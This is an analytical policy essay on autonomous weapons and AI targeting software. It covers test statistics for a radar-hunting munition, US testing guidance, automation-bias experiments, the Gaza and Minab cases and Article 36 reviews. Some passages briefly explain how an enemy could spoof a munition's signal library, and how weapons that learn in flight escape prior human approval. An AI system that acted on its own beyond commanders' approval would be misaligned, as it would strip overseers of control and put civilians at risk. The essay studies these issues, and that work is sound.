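If the munition's true chance of attacking a civilian emitter is *p*, the chance of 300 trials without an error is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. A munition with an error rate above 1% would make no errors in 300 trials less than one time in twenty, so the tests rule out such a rate at 95% confidence. In general, *n* trials without an error rule out rates above roughly 3/*n* at that confidence. The true rate may be much lower than 1%, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

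Suppose the search area covers 200 km² and holds 10 civilian emitters, all of which the munition examines. At a 1% error rate, the expected number of wrong engagements is 10 × 0.01, or 0.1 per flight. An area of 20 km² with the same density would hold one emitter, and the expected number would fall to 0.01. A munition with a single warhead can make only one wrong strike, so its chance of making one over the larger area is slightly under 10%, and lower still if it finds a real radar first.

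| Search area | Test record | Highest error rate not ruled out | Civilian emitters | Expected wrong engagements per sortie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 km² | 300 trials, no errors | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 20 km² | 300 trials, no errors | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 200 km² | 3,000 trials, no errors | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 |

Shrinking the area to a tenth therefore reduces the calculated risk by as much as 2,700 more error-free trials would. A commander can set the smaller area in minutes, and an enemy cannot jam that limit. These are good reasons to count a limit on area as real control, since it restricts what the weapon can hit even though nobody can intervene after launch.

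A time limit helps because fewer civilian emitters enter the area during a shorter flight. If five more arrive in the 200 km² every hour, a two-hour flight encounters 20 instead of 10, and the expected number of wrong engagements doubles from 0.1 to 0.2.

Second, the commander's assessment has less time to go out of date. Suppose there is a 5% chance each hour that civilians will move so close to a radar that striking it would be unlawful. The chance that this has happened is about 10% after two hours, but less than 1% after ten minutes. If the munition then struck the radar, it would hit what its designers intended, so testers who count only wrong targets would record a success.

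The effect of limits on target type is harder to quantify. A library with fewer military signals should match fewer civilian signals by mistake, but measuring the reduction would require new trials.

All these limits have a military drawback. A mobile radar can drive out of a 20 km² box, so the commander needs fairly good intelligence about where it is. As the box shrinks, choosing a class of target becomes more like choosing a particular radar, and it becomes more convincing to claim that a human has already judged the strike. At the Group's final session in 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, one delegate argued that once personnel have determined the specific target, "the critical targeting judgment has already been made by the human". That argument does not apply when the commander has chosen only a class of radars within a 200 km² area.

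### What the calculation leaves out

The 3/*n* rule is valid only if the trials resemble the sorties. Trials over a quiet range in good weather measure the munition's error rate only in those conditions. The ICRC considers these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, because of hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with other systems, including the enemy's.

The rule also assumes that each trial is independent. Suppose testers make 15 passes over each of only 20 models of civilian radar, and the munition either always or never mistakes a given model for a military one. Their 300 results then count as only 20 independent trials, so they cannot rule out an error rate of up to about 14%. At that rate, the expected number of wrong matches over the larger area would be 1.4.

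A whole fleet can share such an error. If every munition carries the same faulty library, a hundred of them may treat the same type of harbour radar as a target. Even if an officer notices after the first strike, nobody can call off the munitions already in flight unless they have communication links. The average number of mistakes per sortie might be no higher than with independent errors, but the mistakes would be clustered in the same sorties.

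Enemy deception is deliberate. An enemy who learns how the munition recognises a radar can broadcast a copy of the radar's signal from a place where a strike would kill civilians, or switch off its real radars so that the munition finds only civilian emitters. The enemy would look for conditions the testers had missed, so the average error rate in earlier trials would be a poor guide to how often the munition would err in an attack.

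### What official testers ask for

Much of the most useful public evidence on testing comes from the United States. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires operational testers to evaluate AI with data that the developers have never seen and that shares no examples with the training data. The data must represent real operations and include unfamiliar conditions. Testers must also examine attempts to poison the system's data or deceive it, and assess whether users can predict its actions and react when it behaves unexpectedly.

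Testers might keep a private collection of civilian radar recordings and play them to the munition under jamming. This would address some weaknesses in the illustrative trials, since engineers could not tune the library to pass a test they had not seen.

The US Department of Defense acknowledges that such tests have limits. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that an autonomous system could easily face billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, background traffic, enemy action and other factors. Some machine-learning components are also "black boxes", with no physical model that lets testers predict how they will behave between the conditions tested. An engineer who has measured a bomb's fall at two wind speeds can calculate its fall at a speed in between, but a classifier that works in light rain and in heavy rain might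 still fail in moderate rain.

Testers would not need to try every combination of conditions if they could sample them at random. A pollster can learn about a country of 60 million from a thousand people chosen this way. Testers cannot draw such a sample from a battle that has not happened, against an enemy who is still deciding what to do. Simulation lets them try far more conditions, but they then have to show that the simulation resembles the war.

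CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with how it performs in operations. The munition might match signals very accurately in tests and still tend to find radars parked near houses, if those are the radars the enemy leaves switched on.

The manual does not cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI. The Pentagon plans to add them when testing procedures mature. A commander who relied on prior decisions when using a weapon with either kind of AI would have a particularly weak basis for doing so.

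The Department of Defense also states in the guidebook that removing the operator shifts responsibility and risk for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. Before launch, the commander must then rely partly on their judgement, so the commander's own judgement can hardly be better than the test results he or she receives.

### When new tests are necessary

Test results apply to the version of the weapon that was tested, under the conditions of the test. If technicians add one signal to a simple list, the earlier results may remain mostly valid, and testers can concentrate on whether the new entry resembles any civilian radar. Retraining a neural network, however, can change how it handles every signal. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its manual that even training on identical data can produce different models on different runs. After retraining, the 300 trials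 might therefore provide very little evidence about the new version.

Some systems could also keep learning after armed forces field them. According to the guidebook, tests of such a system give only a "snapshot" of its performance. The guidebook's example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. This small change could make it avoid good ground elsewhere. Learning systems can also drift away from the required performance or forget nearly all of their original training.

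Armed forces have a reason to want weapons that learn, because an enemy can study one that never changes and work out how to fool it. Updating weapons often on the ground, and testing each update, would be a safer way to keep up than letting them learn in flight. An update in flight would almost completely undermine the case for relying on prior decisions, because the commander would have approved a different weapon from the one that strikes. The Group dropped a clause on this in September 2026.

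The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as the guidebook quotes it, sets out when testers must return to a system that has already passed its first operational tests:

- After any change, they must check that critical safety features still work, and look for new operating states (modes of behaviour such as searching, tracking and diving).
- At the direction of the Pentagon's head of operational testing, they must run further tests of each new or altered state.
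- If engineers change how the system moves between states, the whole system may need another operational test.
- The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests.

For example, an update might let the munition dive on a signal without tracking it first. Although this would add no new state, it would remove a step that might have caught a mistake, and the whole munition might need testing again. These rules come from the 2023 directive, which the Pentagon was due to revise in 2026.

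The last rule matters because conditions can change so much that a weapon's earlier tests no longer cover them, even if nobody has altered the weapon. The guidebook mentions a surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite and then has to work in a war where the enemy blocks the satellite signal. If an air force moves the munition from desert to a coast full of fishing boats, the munition will be using the same library among different civilian emitters.

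A modified weapon may need a new legal review as well as new testing. The ICRC holds that states are obliged to review a weapon again after a modification that alters its function or effects, including one that results from machine learning.

### The case from older weapons and jamming

Armed forces have long used weapons they cannot call back, such as artillery shells. Many missiles guide themselves after launch, some ship defences select and fire at incoming missiles by themselves, and mines lie unattended until a target sets them off. If the law permits all of these, governments need a reason to treat the radar-hunting munition differently.

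| Weapon | What people choose beforehand | How long the choice must hold | Whether anyone can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile | A particular target | Often minutes | Sometimes |
| Close-in ship defence | A type of threat near one ship | Seconds per engagement | Yes, the crew can cancel or suspend firing |
| Anti-vehicle mine | A place and a trigger | Possibly years, unless it disarms itself | Only if someone disarms or clears it |
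| Radar-hunting munition with no link | A type of target, an area and a time limit | Up to two hours | No |

Neither the missile nor the ship defence is a precedent for a weapon that spends two hours over a town, unsupervised, and picks its own target. The missile is a good precedent for committing to an attack in advance, but its user has chosen the target. The ship defence chooses its own targets, but a crew supervises it and it usually operates well away from civilians.

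Mines are the closest precedent, though not a very encouraging one. In 1907 states agreed that some naval mines must become harmless when their users lost control of them. Rules on landmines followed in 1980, and states tightened them in 1996 with requirements such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long the mines stay active. Most states considered these measures inadequate for anti-personnel mines and agreed to ban them in 1997. They did not ban anti-vehicle mines, which suggests they thought limits set in advance could be enough for some targets but not for others.

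The Convention on Cluster Munitions offers better support for relying on decisions made before launch. The treaty does not ban a weapon that scatters explosive submunitions if, among other conditions, it has fewer than ten and each one detects and engages a single target object and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. Supporters of a humanitarian treaty thus accepted limits on number, target and lifetime without requiring anyone to be able to recall the submunitions.

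A more practical argument against a treaty that requires a working link for every attack is that the enemy could jam the link. The air force might then shell the whole area where it suspects a radar, which could kill more civilians than a munition that nobody can recall, and so defeat the purpose of the rule.

Supporters of prior decisions can also question how much control a link to an operator provides. Human Rights Watch itself said that the value of a "kill switch" depends on how long the operator has to use it. Planners may have had hours to study maps and consult a lawyer, while an operator may have a few seconds and a poor picture. Operators may also simply trust the machine. The planners' judgement is probably better in those conditions.

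The best reply is that a commander can set tight limits before launch and also keep a link for aborting the attack. If the link works on half of all flights, someone can still stop an attack on those flights, and the limits apply on the rest. Jamming is therefore a poor reason to build the munition without a link, though it is a good reason not to make every attack depend on one.

The ICRC wants designers to let users monitor a weapon and deactivate it in good time. A weapon that does not allow this would need an effective way to destroy or neutralise itself, and a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. In the ICRC's view, such features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. It also says the law may sometimes require a commander to choose an autonomous weapon that allows rapid intervention over one that does not.

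### What evidence would settle it

For a particular class of weapon, much of the disagreement is about facts that armed forces could measure. The benefit of a link between the operator and the weapon depends on how often circumstances change after launch, how often the operator would notice, and how often the link would still work in time to stop the strike.

If operators notice 60% of changes and the link works half the time, they would prevent 30% of the strikes that had become unlawful since launch. Using the earlier figure of a 5% chance of such a change each hour, they would prevent about three strikes in every 100 two-hour flights that end at a radar, but only about one in every 400 ten-minute flights. The case for a compulsory link would be much stronger for the long flights.

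Armed forces could estimate how often circumstances change between launch and strike by comparing images of the target's surroundings at both times. They could test operators by showing them recorded flights, some with an ambulance or a bus added near the radar, and counting missed changes and false alarms. Independent testers could try the munition on civilian emitters that its engineers had never seen, and have a team acting as the enemy try to deceive it. The results would also have to include the harm that the likely alternative, such as shelling, would cause.

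Such evidence could support different rules for different weapons. Over open sea, circumstances rarely change much in the few seconds before a ship's defences intercept a target, so limits set beforehand may be enough even if the crew has no time to intervene. Ireland, which generally wants more control, accepted in May 2025 that open sea might require less direct control than a populated area. Prior limits may well be enough for a short flight against radars in empty desert too. They probably aren't enough for a two-hour search over towns, unless the data turned out to be surprisingly good. Weapons that target people are the hardest to justify on the basis of prior decisions.

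Measurements cannot show how much risk is acceptable, because the law does not set a number. Human Rights Watch also objects to starting from the setting, arguing that the level of human control should determine where a weapon may be used. It says weapons that are safe in remote places tend to spread or be misused once they exist. Even good results from a desert would not stop a buyer from flying the same munition over a city.

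## Does approving a machine's target count as human judgement?

A commander who launches the radar-hunting munition must judge its strikes in advance. With a decision-support system, an officer can judge each recommended strike shortly before ordering it, so the judgement has less time to go out of date. But the officer may have half a minute, one blurred satellite image and forty more recommendations waiting. An officer in that position has almost no basis for refusing a target, despite having full authority to do so.

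Although definitions of autonomous weapons usually leave this software out, the war in Iran made it a central subject of the June 2026 exchanges.

### The pace of the Iran war

The United States and Israel began their air campaign on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said that the Maven Smart System helped them choose weapons as well as targets, as Klare reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven, built by Palantir, lets staff plan a strike in minutes instead of hours or days by clicking and dragging in a single program, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it, as Harper reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

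According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but each decision could have taken longer, because planners had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand and many officers can work at once. Reviewing 1,000 targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours of work, or about 42 people on twelve-hour shifts.

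Armed forces also want this software because it needs fewer people. Before the war, 20 people using Maven in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). If 20 people worked twelve-hour shifts and did nothing but review 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time. It is therefore hard to judge the quality of review from the number of strikes without also knowing how many people reviewed the targets.

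In September, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

### Nominal control

Ingvild Bode made a similar argument in Geneva on 16 June, in the session on deployment and use. In her speaking notes, Bode (2026) asks governments to consider human agency, "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes". She calls control "nominal" when people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical functions but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to perform them, so having the final say over a target is not enough.

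Her three conditions are useful because a person can meet one without meeting another. One officer may have an hour to decide but see only the machine's summary. Another may have the complete file but only thirty seconds to read it. A third may have enough time and evidence but be too tired to use them after fourteen hours on shift.

Bode proposed two steps, drawn from a European research project she led. The first is to connect the people who use a system with those who designed and tested it, and to give users a way to contest its output. Users would cross-check recommendations against other data and intelligence, which would also keep their own skills from fading. If the system kept labelling weather radars as military ones, for example, the officer would tell the engineers. The second is to document consistently, so that knowledge, concerns and risks are communicated along the chain of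 command.

Governments could take both steps without a treaty, but neither guarantees the officer more time, one of the three things Bode says people lack. She also acknowledges that contestation depends on an organisation's openness to feedback, which is hard to create through rules.

Marta Bo and Taylor Kate Woodcock, researchers at the Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, attended the exchanges, and Asser Institute (2026) summarises their views. Woodcock argues that sustained reliance on AI can subtly change how commanders make legal assessments, because the software shapes what they believe the facts to be. It may also remove "friction points", the moments when someone has to stop and verify a target. For example, if an analyst who finds a radar has to ask a colleague to check the imagery, the request causes delay but gives the colleague a chance to object. Software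 that combines the two steps avoids the delay but also removes the colleague's chance to object.

Bo writes about responsibility for war crimes, which usually depends on what a person knew and intended. An officer who sincerely believed the software's output was correct might plead a mistake of fact. If everyone in the chain relied on the same wrong entry, prosecutors might find that nobody had the necessary intent.

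Bo and Woodcock want governments to study how these systems affect human agency and to work out protective measures with developers and operators. They also want governments to clarify which extra precautions the law requires when a commander uses such software, consider companies' liability, and apply international law during development, procurement and review. Their requests extend beyond targeting, because software that analyses threats could influence whether a state goes to war, and checking individual strikes would not address that influence.

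### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead people to act on a false alert or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment, which surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The experiment also varied how competent and well tested the adviser sounded.

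Participants with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew most. Answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was said to be. If soldiers behave the same way, a very short course on AI could make some of them worse at judging its advice, by replacing suspicion with unfounded confidence.

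In May 2025, Kahn and her colleagues repeated the experiment with cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 completed the survey. The researchers compared these cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier public sample. The cadets were less prone to distortion and trusted the algorithm more appropriately.

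This is some of the little behavioural evidence available from a military group, and it is mildly encouraging. But the researchers admit they cannot prove training made the difference. The public also took the survey earlier, no later than June 2023, and attitudes to AI may have changed a lot before the cadets took it. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

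Kahn and colleagues also cite Lyell and Coiera's review of earlier research, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was constantly very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore not solve the problem, because an officer is less likely to look for mistakes as they become rarer.

Experiments like these isolate the effect of advice well, because the researchers know the right answer and can give similar people the same advice from a human or a machine. But they cannot easily reproduce a commander demanding more targets, a shift with hundreds of recommendations, the fear of letting an enemy escape, or the knowledge that a mistake could kill someone. Time pressure and fatigue would probably worsen over-reliance on the machine, so the cadets may well have done better in the experiment than they would in a war.

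The experiments also assume that people have some evidence of their own to compare with the machine's advice. In a real targeting cell, the officer and the software may both depend on the same faulty database.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe. Human failures also contributed, and established practice favoured the automated settings.

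A British military inquiry found that the crew who fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. A person made the decision, which would satisfy a rule requiring human approval, but that person had little time to question the machine and was poorly prepared to do so.

The reverse happened in 1988, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule that encouraged officers to overrule their machines more often would have prevented the kind of accident where a crew accepts a machine's error, but at the risk of causing more like the Vincennes.

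### Gaza

Israeli forces have used two decision-support systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected combatants. Accounts differ on how carefully officers checked the results. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call quoted unnamed intelligence officers who said they spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender had marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

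Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They cite later reporting and write that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

If so, the commanders who set the threshold made the most important judgement. If they accept a 10% chance that a person on the list is not a combatant, an officer who conscientiously checks that each file meets the threshold will still approve about ten non-combatants in every hundred people. More time would not reduce that number unless the officer could also apply a stricter standard.

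### Iran and the school in Minab

American commanders had used Maven in combat before the Iran war. In early 2024, after they bombed sites in Iraq, Central Command's chief technology officer said that machine learning had helped identify the targets. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, says this was the first time the US military had made such a statement about individual strikes. Airwars recorded reports of up to three civilian deaths, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty. The admission does not show whether the software contributed to that casualty.

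The most important case from 2026 is the strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, Iran. The school shared a block with buildings used by the Revolutionary Guard's navy, according to Just Security. It had once been part of the base but was walled off from it by 2016. About 260 students were there when the strike hit on the first morning of the war, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Iranian state media put the dead at 168, most of them children, but other estimates differ.

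It is well established that at least one American missile hit the school. AP (2026) found this by reconstructing the attack, and early Pentagon reviews pointed the same way, according to people familiar with them. The administration has not directly accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

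There is also good evidence that old intelligence led the attackers to the building. Officials told The Washington Post (2026) that an intelligence error on the target list was probably the cause. President Trump has called a mistake or old intelligence "possible", but doubted that anyone could produce a conclusive report.

What commanders knew is less certain. Unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The warnings were alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon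 told CNN that its investigation was continuing.

No public evidence shows that AI proposed the school as a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This doesn't show that the school was one of them, and Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Pentagon officials insist that Maven does not select targets on its own and that commanders decide on every strike.

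In September, a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission concluded that the attackers had aimed at the school building, not hit it by accident while attacking the base. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its finding of "recklessness", which concerns the failure to verify the target and does not require that the attackers knew it was a school. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

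The mission's approach partly addresses Bo's worry about intent. An officer who had no reason to doubt the database could plead a mistake of fact, but that plea would be much harder for a commander who had dismissed an alert, if a court accepted recklessness as enough.

### Which check failed

The reports describe two different failures. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note and the relevant systems did not exchange data. If that was the whole problem, a reviewer with plenty of time might still have approved the strike. Semafor notes that someone with outdated information would have had little reason to suspect anything without comparing new satellite images with old ones.

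CNN's sources say the software warned people that its information was old and they went ahead anyway, which is closer to the opposite of automation bias. Both accounts may be true, because an alert about old intelligence would not necessarily mention a school.

In one account the reviewer had no independent evidence, and in the other the commander was impatient with a warning he or she had received, so neither is a typical case of an officer trusting a machine too much. The software may still have contributed by making so many strikes possible so quickly. Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told Newsweek that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as they can (O'Connor).

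Fewer people may also have been able to object. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had drastically cut a Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026). A White House spokeswoman replied that the United States does not target civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, whether a person or a machine put the school on the target list.

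### The case for using the software

According to the United Nations summary, several governments told the Secretary-General that AI could make human error less likely and improve a commander's understanding of civilian surroundings. The Minab case partly supports this. Public information showed a school on the site, and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Software could compare old and new images of every planned target overnight, which few human staffs have time to do.

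US Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes after the strike, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself.

These are worthwhile improvements, but if CNN's sources are right, the earlier version already gave warnings that commanders could ignore. A better design would block a strike until a named person had rechecked the old intelligence. The delay would rarely matter for a building that has stood in the same place for years.

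Whether a person and a machine do better together depends on how independent their judgements are. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, and under 30% in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts identified 84%. The figures are old and Maven has probably improved. At the 60% and 84% rates, if the analyst's and the software's mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about only 6% of objects (0.16 × 0.40), and the analyst could recheck the objects on which they disagreed. Real mistakes are seldom unrelated, because the same camouflage or the same old map can fool both. An analyst who adopted all the software's answers would fall from 84% to 60%.

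### What governments propose

Governments have taken up some remedies much more readily than others.

| Measure | What governments have said or endorsed | What it would do for a rushed officer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The Political Declaration asks for training to reduce automation bias; the A Coruña text adds a familiarisation period | Makes the software's weak points familiar, but adds no time or evidence |
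| Logging | The A Coruña text recommends records that investigators can follow; South Korea wants staff to trace how a system reached its output | Little at the moment of decision, unless the officer expects someone to read the log |
| Right to refuse | France wants an operator or commander to be able to check results against orders and the law; Mexico wants people to decide on overrides | Helps if refusing carries no penalty |
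| Minimum review time | Governments warned the UN that AI shortens decisions; neither the Declaration nor the A Coruña text sets a minimum | Gives the officer time, but no new evidence to examine |
| Limit on the number of targets | The December 2025 weapons draft would limit an autonomous weapon's engagements; the Declaration and the A Coruña text set no such limit for targeting software | Gives more time for each target and reduces fatigue |

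The popular measures don't slow anyone down. This is understandable, because governments also told the UN that speed is one of AI's main advantages and that its scale can multiply a force's strength. The UN summary lists automation bias as a result of "insufficiently trained human operators", which makes training the obvious remedy, and the West Point results lend this some support. But training would not have given a reviewer the missing note about Minab.

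A single minimum review time for every strike would be a bad rule, because an officer watching a rocket launcher prepare to fire may have only seconds. Governments could set a minimum only for planned strikes on fixed sites, such as buildings, where an hour's delay does little military harm and the risk to civilians is often high. The school in Minab was a fixed site, and the attackers chose when to start the war.

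Operators who have the right to refuse a target need protection from their superiors as well as a button for rejecting it. In 2025 analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, contrary to Trump's claim. Cohen reports that the assessment outraged the White House and Hegseth, and that the agency's director later lost his job. The dispute was about the results of strikes and not the choice of a target, but a junior officer could easily conclude from it that contradicting superiors is risky.

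### Records that would show a real review

A log with just a name and a time shows only that somebody clicked to approve the target. A useful log would also record how long the officer had the file open, which evidence they looked at, how old that evidence was, and whether any of it came from a source the software had not used. It should list every alert, who dismissed it and why. Investigators would also need to know how many other targets the officer handled on that shift, and what happened when officers refused to approve a target.

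The share of recommendations that officers approve is a poor measure of how carefully they review them. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A careful officer rejects 30 of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 20 sound ones. A careless officer rejects 50 at random. Both approve 95%, but the careful officer approves 20 wrong targets and the careless one about 47.

Armed forces could tell these officers apart by adding known errors to exercises, such as a school listed as a barracks. They could give one group the complete file with the software's recommendation and another group the same file without the recommendation. If the second group rejected 70 of 100 false targets and the first only 40, the recommendation would be seriously impairing the officers' judgement. The design is much the same as Horowitz and Kahn's, but it would use working officers, real software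 and a realistic number of targets. A government could publish the results without revealing any actual target.

After a real attack, the best evidence comes from comparing what the reviewers saw with what was there. American analysts finished the first two stages of such an assessment within a week of the Minab strike. The usual third stage, a full review of imagery and other intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen's sources. One American official said a separate independent investigation had replaced it, and that the failures went back years. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first report in April. The Pentagon had still not released the findings in September, so outsiders could not check who saw the alerts or how long anyone spent on the target.

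## Does existing law already cover the early stages, and who would check?

Outsiders know little about who approved the Minab strike or why, and they usually know even less about decisions made years before an attack, when engineers design a weapon and testers decide that it works well enough. Governments that see little need for new rules say existing law already covers those stages. Their best support is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to review the legality of new weapons.

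### What Article 36 requires

When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or a new "means or method of warfare", it must review whether using it would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The state cannot lawfully field a weapon whose use would be illegal in all circumstances, and the reviewers should restrict the use of one that would be illegal in some. Buchan (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that this is one of the few rules of humanitarian law that apply in peacetime.

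For the radar-hunting munition, a brief review would come when officials first study the idea. A more thorough one would follow during development, when lawyers could examine the signal library and early test results. If that went well, the last review, before the munition enters service, could be fairly short. Reviewers must consider every rule of international law that binds their state, including human rights law. But they assess only the weapon's normal or expected use and do not have to decide whether it is ethical.

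Lawyers reviewing a weapon cannot know years in advance whether a particular strike will be proportionate, but they can set conditions for the weapon's use. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately in worse conditions. The reviewers would tell commanders about these limits. If technical experts could not show that a system was predictable, reviewers might also require direct human control whenever it is deployed.

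Article 36 does not itself require anyone to control an attack. Lawyers could approve a munition with no radio link if they concluded that commanders could use it lawfully over open desert. The article also does not specify how to carry out a review, as the ICRC notes in its 2006 guide, and a single official may do it. Existing law therefore requires a person to assess the weapon, but whether a person must also be able to stop a strike depends largely on how strict the reviewers are.

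### Why AI makes reviews harder

Software updates are the most obvious difficulty. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, who study weapon reviews, write in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025) that armed forces acquire some AI more like a service than a product. Developers keep changing this AI, so one review before purchase is not enough.

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes an example that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. An enemy puts tyres on its tanks, and the other side's sensors no longer recognise them. Engineers respond with a software update, which lawyers may then have to review while the fighting continues.

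Buchan thinks a new review is needed only after a material change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but modifying defensive cyber software to attack enemy networks would. According to a United Nations transcript, Britain also preferred the word "material" in September 2026 because reviewers are familiar with it. Australia goes further and says it will extend reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life cycle.

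The materiality test works well when engineers can predict what a change will do. It is less useful for a retrained neural network, because they may not know whether the change is material until the new version is tested. Lawyers could save time by approving a range of updates in advance. For the munition, they might let technicians add any enemy radar signal that differs by at least a set margin from those of all known civilian radars, and require a new review for any other change.

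A state that buys a weapon has to conduct its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another government's conclusions. Buchan notes that Britain does this even for equipment already in service with another country's forces. The rule makes sense because the buyer may intend to use the weapon in places where the seller never tested it.

A munition's manufacturer may hold most of the test data. Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and proprietary claims can prevent companies from sharing it with states. A government that buys the munition without securing access to this data may be unable to do the review the law requires.

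Decision-support systems may not need a review, depending on how a state reads Article 36. They are not weapons, but they may be "means of warfare", which lawyers typically define as equipment that directly affects a force's offensive capability. Software that only maps terrain would not qualify, but Buchan concludes that Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems do because they help people identify targets, even though people make the final decision.

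The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not other means of warfare. The Maven system might therefore go unreviewed unless officials treat it as an integral part of a weapon. So could the software that recommends where the radar-hunting munition should search, even though a bad recommendation could send a lawful munition over a town.

### Who is bound and who carries out reviews

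Additional Protocol I has 175 parties, according to Wikipedia's entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, but several governments prominent in this debate are not parties. The table shows governments' treaty status, taken from another version of that entry, *Protocol I*, and which of them are known to conduct reviews, according to Buchan.

| State | Additional Protocol I | Known reviews |
|---|---|---|
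| United States | Signed in 1977, never ratified | Yes, as a matter of policy |
| Israel | Never signed | Yes; it calls reviews the best way to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare |
| India | Never signed | None known |
| Pakistan | Signed in 1977, never ratified | None known |
| Türkiye | Never signed | None known |

Article 36 would still bind these five states if it reflected customary law. The United States expressly denies that it does, and Israel has stopped short of saying so. Buchan sees another possible source of the duty in the 1949 Geneva Conventions, which bind all five. They require states "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law, which he thinks means a state must review a weapon before fielding it.

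He considers this duty narrower than Article 36 because it does not require reviews while a weapon is being studied or developed. If he is right, India must check the finished munition but has no similar duty while its engineers are designing it. That would seriously weaken the argument, which India and other governments make, that existing law covers every stage.

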